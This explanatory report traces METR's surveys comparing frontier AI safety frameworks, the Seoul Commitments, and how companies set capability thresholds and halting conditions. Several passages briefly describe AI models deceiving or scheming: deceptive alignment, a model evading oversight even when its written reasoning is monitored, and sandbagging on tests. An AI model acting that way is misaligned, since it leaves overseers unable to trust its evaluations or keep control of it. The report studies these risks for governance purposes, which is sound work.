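# METR's surveys of common elements in frontier AI safety policies, and their influence on codes and laws

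## Frontier safety policies before METR compared them, 2023 to mid-2024

A frontier safety policy, also called a framework, is a document in which an AI developer sets out in advance how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if the tests find them. The first one appeared in September 2023. Since August 2024 METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has published surveys titled "Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies", which compare these documents and list the provisions they share. The first edition covered three companies, and the December 2025 edition covered twelve. In 2025 the European Union published a code of practice, and California passed a law, that call for much the same kind of document. It is hard to judge whether the people who drafted those texts used METR's surveys without knowing what other material they could have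 used, and much of it already existed by the summer of 2024.

### A commitment worked through

Most of these policies are based on if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, explained it the following year in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it delays deployment or further development if it needs time to implement them. His example is a model that can guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Few people have the expertise to do this today, and a model that could replace an expert adviser would make that expertise widely available.

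The developer first defines the "if", which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. In his example, a model crosses the tripwire when a malicious person following its step-by-step advice would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The company must then deploy the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting this advice. It must also store the model only where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A company that cannot meet both requirements should neither deploy the model nor keep it. Karnofsky expects the company to pause development once it sees warning signs that the tripwire is near, so that it does not cross the tripwire before finding out that it cannot meet them.

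Each safeguard fails without the other. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. Even if a developer prevented every jailbreak, anyone with a copy of the weights could undo the refusal training and recover the dangerous model. That could be a thief or, if the company had released the weights openly, any member of the public.

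A commitment of this form requires little until a model has the capability, and people who disagree about how soon one will can still agree on the conditional. Those two features account for most of its political appeal. The condition is hard to word, because a phrase like "substantial chance" has to be turned into a test with a defined threshold before the commitment is binding.

### METR's proposal and its part in the first policies

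Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded METR in 2022, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard. It began as ARC Evals, the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, and took its present name on 4 December 2023, according to the dates in METR's *Updates*. The team was still called ARC Evals when it published its proposal, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, on 26 September 2023. The proposal described a policy that specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling up until those measures improve.

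A good policy, on this account, has five components:

- Limits: the specific observations about dangerous capabilities that would show it is, or might well be, unsafe to continue.
- Protections: the parts of the developer's current safeguards that are necessary to contain catastrophic risk.
- Evaluation: the procedures for catching early warning signs promptly.
- Response: whether the developer is prepared to pause if a model passes the limits and the protections cannot catch up quickly.
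- Accountability: how outsiders can verify that the developer keeps its commitments, how they can criticise them, and what stops the developer from rewriting the policy in a hurry.

ARC Evals illustrated the scheme with the same bioweapons case that Karnofsky later used, and with autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning an AI agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. For more extreme capabilities, such as those that could cause human extinction, a policy might commit its developer to an indefinite pause. But in some scenarios a developer might continue scaling despite the danger if it thought its rivals' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. ARC Evals also acknowledged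 that the science of testing for catastrophic risks was very new, and that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch the early signs without constantly raising false alarms. Both ARC Evals and Karnofsky hoped that voluntary policies would serve as a prototype for regulation. In a passage revised in October 2023 after readers complained, ARC Evals stressed that it did not intend them as a substitute.

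Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted the first company policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, a week before the proposal came out. In the policy, Anthropic (2023) described its commitments as in the spirit of the framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". It had also consulted ARC Evals on its tests for autonomous replication. In its announcement of the policy, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the broader framework.

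There is less evidence that METR influenced the other two early policies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, an assessment of the first two policies, describes OpenAI's framework of December 2023 as structurally similar to the ARC Evals outline, and notes that ARC Evals had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release. The similarity is real, but it is equally consistent with METR having advised OpenAI, with OpenAI's staff having read the proposal on the web, or with their having read only Anthropic's policy. METR describes its role only in general terms, saying that it "helped propose" such policies and "prototyped" the approach before many developers adopted policies built on it. In *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, its index of published policies, METR still offers support to developers considering one and links to its own example drafts, which it presents as illustrations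 and not recommendations.

METR had therefore helped to shape policies it later surveyed. In the 2023 proposal, ARC Evals had predicted that once several developers had policies, third parties would compare and criticise them. METR then made such a comparison itself, though it was hardly a third party, at least in relation to Anthropic. Its involvement affects how much weight a shared provision carries as evidence, although readers can still check the surveys' quotations against the published policies. If three companies had independently adopted a rule for halting development, their agreement would be some evidence that the rule is sensible, or at least that a company can accept it. If ARC Evals supplied the outline to one company and the others consulted that company's policy when writing their own, their agreement is closer to one opinion than three. The surveys' influence is also harder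 to isolate, because a legislator who borrows a threshold from Anthropic's policy draws on METR's work without having to read a survey.

### The three policies in force by May 2024

Anthropic built its policy on AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It placed its models at the time at level 2. A model reaches level 3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeds at 50 percent of a set of tasks that test for early signs of autonomous replication. Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safeguards were inadequate for the level its models had reached.

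OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, issued as a beta version in December 2023, tracks four categories of risk: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI scores a model's risk in each category as low, medium, high or critical. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), the first of the surveys, quotes the framework's rules that OpenAI may deploy a model only if it scores medium or below after mitigations, and may develop it further only if it scores high or below.

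Google DeepMind had published its Frontier Safety Framework by the Seoul summit in May 2024. The company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines "Critical Capability Levels", the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause harm in each of those ways. METR records that the framework's first version covers autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research.

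### The British list of October 2023

Governments had taken up the idea well before METR compared companies' policies. METR's proposal cites a speech by Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, and a press release from a California state senator, both of which discuss responsible scaling. On 27 October 2023, days before the first international AI Safety Summit, the British government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a list of practices for developers. It presented the practices as options to choose from and said it did not intend to require a particular combination.

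The first of the list's nine processes is "responsible capability scaling". Under that heading, the UK government suggested that developers assess risks before developing or deploying a model, specify risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular mitigations at each threshold, and prepare to pause if the mitigations are not ready. It suggested defining thresholds by observations testable enough that several people with the same information would agree whether a model had met them. It also suggested that developers set lower buffer thresholds to avoid overshooting the real ones, reassess the risk that remains after mitigation, and inform the relevant authorities when a model reaches a threshold. The heading also covers internal accountability and external verification, such as independent audits.

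Six of the remaining processes match voluntary commitments that leading companies made in July 2023: model evaluations and red-teaming (adversarial testing), reporting and information sharing, security for model weights, channels for reporting vulnerabilities, labels for AI-generated material, and research on the risks of AI. The government added two others, monitoring misuse and auditing training data.

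### The Seoul Commitments

Seven months later Britain and South Korea, as hosts of the AI Seoul Summit, obtained similar promises from sixteen companies. The UK government's press release of 21 May, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists the large technology companies Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and Samsung Electronics; the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Cohere, Mistral AI and Inflection AI; and Naver of South Korea, Zhipu.ai of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. On 7 February 2025 the government added four more signatories, which the regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai.

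The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, to give them their full name, are voluntary. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI governance documents. Each signatory undertakes to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. If its approach changes later, it will publish the change and the reasons. Eight numbered paragraphs follow, grouped under three outcomes. The first five concern the management of risk:

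- I. Companies assess the risks of their frontier models across the life cycle: before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They consider the model's capabilities, the context of its use and how well the mitigations work. They also consider results from internal and external evaluations, again as appropriate, such as those by independent evaluators or their home governments.
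- II. They set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and assess whether a model has breached them or how close it is. They define the thresholds with input from trusted actors, including home governments as appropriate, and in line with international agreements those governments have joined. They explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations.
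- III. They explain how they will identify and implement mitigations that keep risks within the thresholds. The examples given are modifying a system's behaviour and robust security for unreleased model weights.
- IV. They set out explicit processes for a model that meets or exceeds a threshold. They develop and deploy further only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below it. In the extreme, if no mitigation can achieve that, they do not develop or deploy the model at all.
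- V. They keep investing in their ability to do all this, including ways to check whether mitigations are adequate and to find additional ones. They contribute to emerging best practice, international standards and the science of risk assessment, and take account of them.

The sixth paragraph concerns accountability and the last two transparency:

- VI. Companies adhere to the first five commitments. To that end they develop internal accountability and governance frameworks, review them continuously, and assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources.
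- VII. They are publicly transparent about how they implement paragraphs I to VI, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. What they cannot publish they still share with trusted actors, including their home governments or an appointed body, as appropriate.
- VIII. They explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the models' risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it.

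The signatories also affirm a list of current best practices. They will carry out internal and external red-teaming, work toward sharing information, protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders, and reward outsiders who find vulnerabilities. They will help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, give priority to research on societal risks, and build systems that address the world's greatest challenges.

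The resemblance to the British list is close. All six processes carried over from July 2023 reappear among the best practices, and "responsible capability scaling" has been expanded into paragraphs I to IV. Those paragraphs also cover METR's limits, protections, evaluation and response almost one for one, so the text alone does not show who borrowed from whom. In the UK government's press release, METR's Barnes welcomed the agreement on "red lines". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, also welcomed it and added that regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

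The Commitments, signed by sixteen companies in May 2024, therefore already included many of the elements METR would later count: thresholds, deployment safeguards, security for weights, a condition for halting, testing before deployment, internal accountability, transparency and published revisions. They mainly lack specificity. They refer only to "severe risks" and name no threat model (a particular route from a model's abilities to severe harm), such as biological weapons, cyberattacks by AI or autonomous replication. The signatories did not promise elicitation, which means trying to draw out the most a model can do. Without it, a reassuring result may show only that the test was weak. They set no interval for repeating tests and no standard for the security of weights. A company that involves no outsiders can satisfy paragraph VIII by saying so. The signatories also did not commit to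 reporting safety incidents to a government or protecting employees who raise concerns.

On the day of the announcement, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had detailed policies of the kind the sixteen companies were promising. The other thirteen had about nine months to write theirs.

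## The first surveys: three policies in 2024, twelve in March 2025

METR published the first edition of its survey on 29 August 2024, three months after the Seoul summit. In its announcement, METR said that the survey's excerpts from the three policies then in force "expand on the high-level objectives" of the Seoul Commitments. The edition is essentially a collection of worked examples, with no scores, rankings or table showing which company's policy contains which elements. METR added counts in March 2025, when it had twelve policies to compare. It drew up the list of elements from the original three policies, so the counts show how widely the elements of those early policies were shared.

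### The August 2024 edition

METR opened the survey by quoting the first four paragraphs of the Seoul commitments. It named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as three developers whose "detailed public commitments" included what those paragraphs call for. Magic, which was developing coding models, also had a policy, but METR mentioned it in a footnote and left it out of the comparison.

From the three policies METR drew eight elements:

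- Covered threat models: the capabilities that would pose a severe risk, and the thresholds at which they would require new mitigations.
- Model weight security: how strongly the developer will protect the weights at different levels of capability.
- Model deployment mitigations: measures such as refusal training and output monitoring that stop users from drawing on a dangerous capability.
- Conditions for halting development and deployment: what the developer will do if a dangerous capability arrives before the safeguards do.
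- Full capability elicitation during evaluations: testing in a way that brings out the most a model can do.
- Timing and frequency of evaluations: when the developer must test, before deployment, during training and afterwards.
- Accountability: outside checks on the tests and on whether the developer keeps to its policy.
- Updating policies over time: an intention to revise the policy as knowledge of the risks improves.

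METR gives each element a one-sentence definition and a short explanation, then quotes the policies with page references. The entry on halting defines it as a commitment to stop deploying a model, and if necessary to stop developing it, when capabilities of concern emerge before the improved mitigations are in place. METR explains that wide access to such a model could enable catastrophic misuse, and that further training would be unsafe if the model is on track for more dangerous capabilities and its weights are poorly protected. It then quotes pages 2 and 10 of Anthropic's policy, page 21 of OpenAI's and page 2 of Google DeepMind's. The main strength of this method is that readers can check for themselves whether the three companies agree. The explanations also cite research, such as a RAND report on the theft of model weights and several papers on jailbreaks, so the edition can serve as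 an introduction for someone who has to write a policy.

Most of the eight elements have a counterpart in the Seoul text, and for those the excerpts add detail that the text lacks. For example, the Commitments refer only to "severe risks", but METR could quote OpenAI's definition of a high risk from biological weapons or cyberattacks. Elicitation has no counterpart, so a signatory that followed METR's list would have promised more than the Commitments required.

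METR used the word "shared" generously. It attributed four threat models to each of the three frameworks: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research. But under cyberattacks and automated research it quoted only OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The closest quotation from Anthropic's 2023 policy appeared under biological weapons and said that the company expected to work with cyber experts on future tests. METR allowed for some of this by counting evaluations described in a company's model card, the document that accompanies a model's release, as well as those in its policy. It also defined accountability loosely, as "exploratory intentions". Google DeepMind met that definition by stating that it was exploring when to alert outside bodies and how to involve independent third parties.

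### What changed in November 2024

Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, and METR reissued the survey the following month. METR kept the same three policies and eight elements, and did not change a word of the summary. Most of the differences are in the excerpts from Anthropic's policy, and some are large.

Anthropic demoted early signs of autonomous replication from a trigger for level 3 to a "checkpoint", which leads to further evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards. It had come to believe that the abilities it first had in mind would not require level 3 protection. It now set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research, and put cyber operations on a list of capabilities to investigate.

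Anthropic also loosened its commitment to pause or delay whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that offered the same level of assurance. Anthropic still promised stronger steps if those measures failed, including withdrawing the model or deleting its weights, but expected these steps would "rarely be necessary".

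Anthropic's policy became much more detailed on accountability. In August, METR had quoted a single sentence from Anthropic on the subject, which recommended external audits for a future level 4 laboratory. The November excerpt has ten numbered items, including a way for staff to report non-compliance anonymously and a roughly annual third-party review of whether Anthropic had followed its procedures.

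None of this changed the list of elements. METR still named autonomous replication as a threat model common to the three companies, even though the first excerpt under that heading was Anthropic's explanation of why it had dropped the threshold. Surveys organised by headings tend to have this problem, because a company can strengthen or weaken a provision a good deal while it stays on the list. The August and November editions have similar outlines, although one of the three policies had changed substantially.

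METR also updated the technical background to reflect changes in the models. In August 2024 it reported that current models were not substantially more helpful with biological weapons than a search engine. In November it removed that statement and cited OpenAI's finding that two new models, o1-preview and o1-mini, had reached "medium" risk because they could help experts with operational planning for known biological threats. In March 2025 it quoted OpenAI's view that versions of models like deep research, before mitigations, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create such threats. Helping a novice make a weapon had been the standard hypothetical example in writing about these policies.

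### Twelve policies and nine elements

By March 2025, nine more companies had published policies: Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (only a draft) and Nvidia. METR checked whether these policies had the components it had identified in the first three. The new edition is more than fifty pages long. It keeps the format of definition, explanation and excerpts, and adds a table that shows which companies' policies include each element.

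The number of elements rose from eight to nine because METR separated halting deployment from halting development, giving different reasons for each. A developer halts deployment so that users cannot exploit a capability whose safeguards are weak or missing. It halts development because someone could steal the weights of a partly trained model, and because some risks can only be detected and addressed during training. METR's example of such a risk is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while they are monitoring it but secretly pursues its own.

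In smaller changes to the list, METR renamed "covered threat models" as "capability thresholds", with much the same definition, and gave threat models a separate table. The accountability element now required intentions to implement both internal and external oversight, rather than exploratory intentions. The number of widely shared threat models fell from four to three: biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. METR now grouped autonomous replication with persuasion and deceptive alignment, as threat models that only some of the policies cover.

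The table below gives METR's counts. The figures for the nine newcomers and the names of the absentees follow from its lists of companies.

| Element | All 12 policies | The 9 newcomers | Absent from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 6 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Model weight security | 11 | 8 | Naver |
| Deployment mitigations | 11 | 8 | Cohere |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 5 | Magic, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
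| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 4 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia |
| Capability elicitation | 7 | 4 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Evaluation frequency | 9 | 6 | Meta, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Accountability | 10 | 7 | xAI, Nvidia |
| Updating the policy | 12 | 9 | None |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, G42 and Microsoft have all nine elements. Meta lacks only a schedule for evaluations, on METR's reading, and Amazon lacks only a condition for halting development. Magic has seven elements, Naver and xAI have five each, and Cohere and Nvidia have three each.

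The March 2025 survey split the single halting element of 2024 into two, one for halting deployment and one for halting development. Nine of the twelve policies contain at least one of these, but only six contain both. Naver and Amazon committed to holding back deployment but not to halting development, while METR credited Magic with a commitment on development but not deployment. Under the single element, METR would have had to decide whether a commitment to only one counted.

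METR attached several warnings to the comparison. It wrote that each policy is unique and reflects a distinct approach to risk. Cohere and Nvidia emphasise domain-specific risks and do not focus solely on catastrophe. Cohere's policy covers risks to its business customers, including malware, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code, which partly explains why it has only three of the nine elements. xAI and Magic rely heavily on scores on standard tests, while most of the others describe dangerous capabilities in words. Magic's main trigger is a score of 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. METR also noted that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable, so a policy could have all nine elements and still permit more risk than many people would accept. In its index of published policies, METR added that including a document "should not be considered an endorsement"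 of its substance. It hoped that making the policies accessible would lead to more comparison and criticism.

### The limits of starting from three policies

The totals out of twelve make agreement look wider than it was. METR had built its list from the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so those three were likely to have every element on it. This was not certain, because METR had split one element in two and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had revised their policies since August. Still, the nine policies added since are a better test of agreement. Seven of all twelve policies have a condition for halting development, but only four of the nine added ones do. The same is true of elicitation. Across all nine elements, the added policies have 57 of a possible 81, or 70 percent.

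This design can show how far a template had spread, but not why. All nine newcomers had signed the Seoul Commitments, which already covered most of the list. They could also read the three earlier policies and METR's survey, or ask METR for help. A company with eight of the nine elements might have taken them from any of these sources. Elicitation is the only element in the table that the Seoul Commitments cannot explain, yet Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon included it. They may have followed the earlier policies or METR's list, although a company with experienced testers could have thought of it independently.

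METR's table shows no halting condition of either kind in the policies of Cohere, xAI and Nvidia, although all three had promised one in Seoul. It also shows no capability thresholds in the policies of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, although every signatory had promised thresholds of some sort. The missing capability thresholds are not necessarily a breach, because the Commitments ask for thresholds of intolerable risk, which a company could define without reference to a model's capabilities. Still, signing the Commitments in May 2024 did not reliably predict what a company's policy would contain.

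Because METR started from a fixed list, its table also cannot include a provision found only in the newcomers' policies, however many of them have it. METR noted that some companies without frontier models had promised intensive evaluation only when their models approached frontier performance, and it quoted Magic, G42 and Microsoft as examples. Magic committed to building a full system of dangerous-capability tests only once its models passed its coding benchmark. G42 presumes that its model is below a threshold if the model performs worse on relevant public benchmarks than an outside model known to be definitively below that threshold. This kind of provision makes sense for a company some way behind the leaders, but the three leaders had little reason to write one. It might have become a tenth element if METR had drawn up a new list from all twelve policies. The list also has no place for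 Microsoft's requirement that, before executives approve a model, they receive a case that its marginal benefits outweigh any remaining risk.

Because the first survey covered only three policies, the choice of which to include could also change which elements counted as common. Magic had a policy in August 2024, and METR found no commitment to elicitation when it coded Magic's policy in March 2025. The text was presumably the same, since METR's index gives no revision date. If METR had included Magic as a fourth example in 2024, elicitation would not have been common to every policy in the survey and might never have made the list.

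METR's March 2025 survey covered twelve of the twenty companies that had signed the Seoul Commitments. It left out IBM, which METR thought had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung, whose framework concerns on-device AI. METR's index lists six more signatories that had published no such policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Seven of the twelve policies surveyed included a condition for halting development, which is seven of the twenty that companies had promised.

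### Borderline cases in the coding

METR used definitions of about a sentence each to decide whether a policy contained an element, and several of its March 2025 decisions could have gone the other way.

xAI is the plainest case. METR counted its draft as having capability thresholds, but the thresholds in the draft are placeholders, written as "X%" with a suggested figure beside each. xAI intended to choose the benchmarks and set the numbers in a later version. It also planned to use the scores to judge whether its safeguards were adequate, whereas METR's definition concerns levels of ability at which new safeguards become necessary. A stricter reader would have put the number of policies with capability thresholds at eight.

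METR's coding is harder to defend for the two elements on halting deployment and halting development. Google DeepMind wrote in its revised framework that its response to a flagged model "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold, and METR counted this as a commitment to both. Magic promised that before publicly deploying a model beyond the current frontier of coding performance, it would test the model for dangerous capabilities and ensure it had sufficient protective measures. In the August 2024 footnote, METR described this policy as a commitment not to deploy such models without testing and mitigations. In March 2025, it quoted the promise under the timing of evaluations and recorded Magic as having no condition for halting deployment. On an ordinary reading, Magic's promise is firmer than Google DeepMind's. Recoding both companies would leave the count for halting deployment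 at eight, with Magic replacing Google DeepMind, and reduce the count for halting development to six.

A company can also get credit for an element with very little text. METR cited the same short passage from Naver's framework for both deployment mitigations and halting deployment. In that passage, Naver stated that it should deploy AI systems only if their safeguards have proven effective, but it didn't describe the safeguards. Nvidia got credit for deployment mitigations with a plan to restrict the fine-tuning of frontier models in one of its software tools. These entries count the same in the table as Anthropic's seven criteria for showing that a deployed model can withstand persistent misuse.

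Differences of one or two policies between rows therefore mean little, including the difference between eight policies for halting deployment and seven for halting development. The gap between describing safeguards and committing to halt is wider and more reliable. Eleven of the twelve companies described some protection for their weights, and eleven described some safeguard on deployment, but only six committed to halting both deployment and development if their protections proved inadequate, or five if Google DeepMind's "may" does not count.

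METR looked only at the frameworks themselves, and it noted that some companies may cover parts of accountability, such as internal governance or the prevention of non-compliance, in other policies. It recorded two companies, xAI and Nvidia, as lacking accountability because it found no such provisions in their frameworks, but either company may have had them elsewhere.

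## Capability thresholds and the safeguards they trigger

Five of METR's nine elements build on one another. A company identifies the routes to severe harm it is worried about and sets the level of ability at which a model would make one of them possible. It names the safeguards it will need at that level, both for the weights and for the deployed model, and promises to stop if they are not ready. A vague threshold undermines all of these later commitments, because a company can avoid even the strictest promise to halt by always finding that its model has not quite reached the threshold.

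Companies rewrote parts of this chain during 2025, so the date of a quotation matters. Between METR's March and December editions, OpenAI replaced its beta framework of December 2023 with Version 2, and Google DeepMind went from version 2.0 to version 3.0. Anthropic issued version 2.2 of its policy in May, and xAI replaced its February draft with a final text in August. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the May and August dates. It scores the same twelve policies for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. For the other eight companies, METR cites the same titles in both editions, without new version numbers, and repeats nearly all of its quotations. Those policies date from March 2025 or earlier, and Magic's from August 2024 or earlier.

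### Threat models

METR names biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research as the three most common threat models in 2025. Automated research is a less direct danger than the other two. It might advance AI abilities faster than developers can arrange oversight, and Amazon adds that a model capable of it could speed up work on other models that pose biological or cyber risks.

Only six policies in METR's December list cover automated research: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta mentions it, but only as an ability that could enhance a model's other abilities. Every policy except Cohere's covers biological or chemical weapons in some form, and every policy except Naver's covers cyberattacks, if Cohere's concern with malware counts.

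Other threat models appear in a few policies each. Magic sets a level for autonomous replication, which a model reaches if, given its own weights, it could pay for its upkeep through cybercrime and make any number of copies of itself. Naver and xAI list loss of control. NVIDIA lists persuasion and manipulation, as well as large-scale unlawful discrimination. Google DeepMind has two illustrative levels for misalignment. A model reaches the lower level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out that it will undermine human control. At the higher level, the company cannot rule this out even when it monitors the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

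OpenAI and Google DeepMind build similar products and could read each other's policies, but they made opposite changes on persuasion in 2025. OpenAI's beta policy tracked persuasion as one of four categories, and Version 2 dropped it. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 had no such category, but version 3.0 added an exploratory level for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

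A company can also name a threat without setting a threshold for it. In Version 2, OpenAI lists "Research Categories", including autonomous replication, nuclear and radiological weapons, and sandbagging, where a model performs differently in tests than in real use. OpenAI thinks these need more study, or do not cause severe harm directly, and sets no capability thresholds for them. Anthropic names cyber operations but sets no threshold for them either. It does not yet know where the threshold should lie, and it thinks stronger safeguards may prove unnecessary because defenders can use the same abilities. METR left cyber operations out of Anthropic's entry in its March list of threat models but included them in December, although both editions quote the same passage from Anthropic.

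### Five thresholds for biological weapons

The policies agree most closely on the threat of biological weapons, so this threat is a fair test of whether policies that cover the same threat also set the same threshold. The table shows five companies' thresholds, as METR excerpts them. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. "Uplift", a word many of the policies use, is the help a model gives a person beyond what they could do without it.

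| Company and text | Who gets the help | Compared with what | What crosses the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025), level CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Online resources of 2023 (stated in the previous version) | Significant help to create or obtain a weapon and deploy it |
| OpenAI, Version 2 (2025), High level | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | Meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat |
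| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025), CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | The same scenarios without generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Amazon (by March 2025) | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Other publicly available research and tools, such as internet search | Expert-level instruction that enables them to reliably produce and deploy a weapon |
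| xAI, final text (August 2025) | Nobody specified | Nothing specified | The model answers 1 in 20 or more of the restricted questions on an internal test |

The companies' thresholds differ in whom the model would be helping. OpenAI and Anthropic define these people by skill, and Google DeepMind defines them by resources. A trained biologist working alone with little money would count for Google DeepMind but not for OpenAI's High level, and the reverse might be true of a rich amateur. The thresholds also differ in how much help the model must give. Anthropic requires only that the help be significant, whereas Amazon requires that a non-expert be able to reliably produce a weapon and deploy it, which implies a considerably more capable model.

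The baseline may matter more. OpenAI compares its model with the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In the version that METR quoted in March, Anthropic compared what attackers could do with full access to the model against what they could do with 2023-level online resources, given funding and up to a year. These baselines stay fixed, as does Google DeepMind's, which excludes generative AI. Amazon compares its model with whatever is publicly available, which keeps growing. If a rival releases a helpful model to the public, Amazon's model gives less uplift by comparison and could fall back below the threshold, even though nobody is safer.

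Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon do not quantify the amount of help. One could test Anthropic's threshold by giving some novices the model and others only the older resources, then comparing how far each group gets. Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the quoted wording does not specify how large a difference is "significant", so two honest evaluators could disagree about whether the same result puts the model over the threshold.

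Companies can define thresholds with numbers, at least for other threats. OpenAI's critical level for AI research includes a model that, for several months, produces generational improvements in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. In the text quoted in March, Anthropic defined its upper research level as two years of average progress in one year. It estimated that effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so two years of progress in one would mean growth of 35 squared, or roughly 1,000-fold. Magic would count a model as dangerous if it cut an expert attacker's costs of finding new software flaws at least tenfold. These figures are hard to measure, but someone could at least show that a company had got one wrong.

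xAI is the only one of the five with a number for biological weapons, and its number measures something else. The company built a set of harmless and restricted questions on biology and chemistry with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and will accept a model for deployment if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. This measures how often the model refuses. A model with no dangerous knowledge could pass, and so could one that knows how to make a pandemic virus and usually declines to explain. The result gives no indication of when xAI would need stronger safeguards, which is what a capability threshold is for.

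xAI's February draft had come closer to setting a capability threshold. Its limits were provisional, but they were based on scores on tests of knowledge and skill, such as about 15 percent on a virology test where expert virologists average 22.1 percent. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, and that the final text in August no longer contained the draft's capability thresholds. xAI therefore never had to apply the draft thresholds as a binding policy to the model that exceeded them, though the order of events doesn't prove that this was why it removed them.

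Google DeepMind's revision also removed numbers. Version 2.0 had a cyber threshold at which a model reduced the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more, relative to 2024 technology. It also had a research threshold that used a doubling of the rate of progress as an example. Version 3.0 instead uses the phrases "sufficient uplift" for the cyber threshold and "substantially accelerating" for the research threshold.

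OpenAI's changes are subtler. The beta put a model that would let anyone create a known CBRN threat at the critical level, where OpenAI would not develop it further unless mitigations reduced the risk. Version 2 puts models that help novices create known biological or chemical threats at the high level, where OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment and security controls during development. The critical level now covers models that can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the whole process without human intervention. A model that helps a beginner make a known agent therefore no longer triggers the rule on halting development, though the new wording may well better describe what is most dangerous.

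### How a capability threshold differs from a risk threshold

All of these companies except xAI describe something a model can do or help someone do, without stating how much risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains the alternative, a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points. Other industries have such limits. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

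A model's capability does not by itself determine its risk. Suppose that a model raises a novice's chance of carrying out a biological attack by 0.01 percentage points. If 100 people a year try, the model adds about 0.01 expected attacks a year, or one per century. If 1,000 people try, it adds one per decade. A capability threshold would treat these cases alike, but the model adds ten times as much risk in the second. The number of people who try depends partly on how the company releases the model and who can access the weights, so two companies with identical capability thresholds could accept very different risks.

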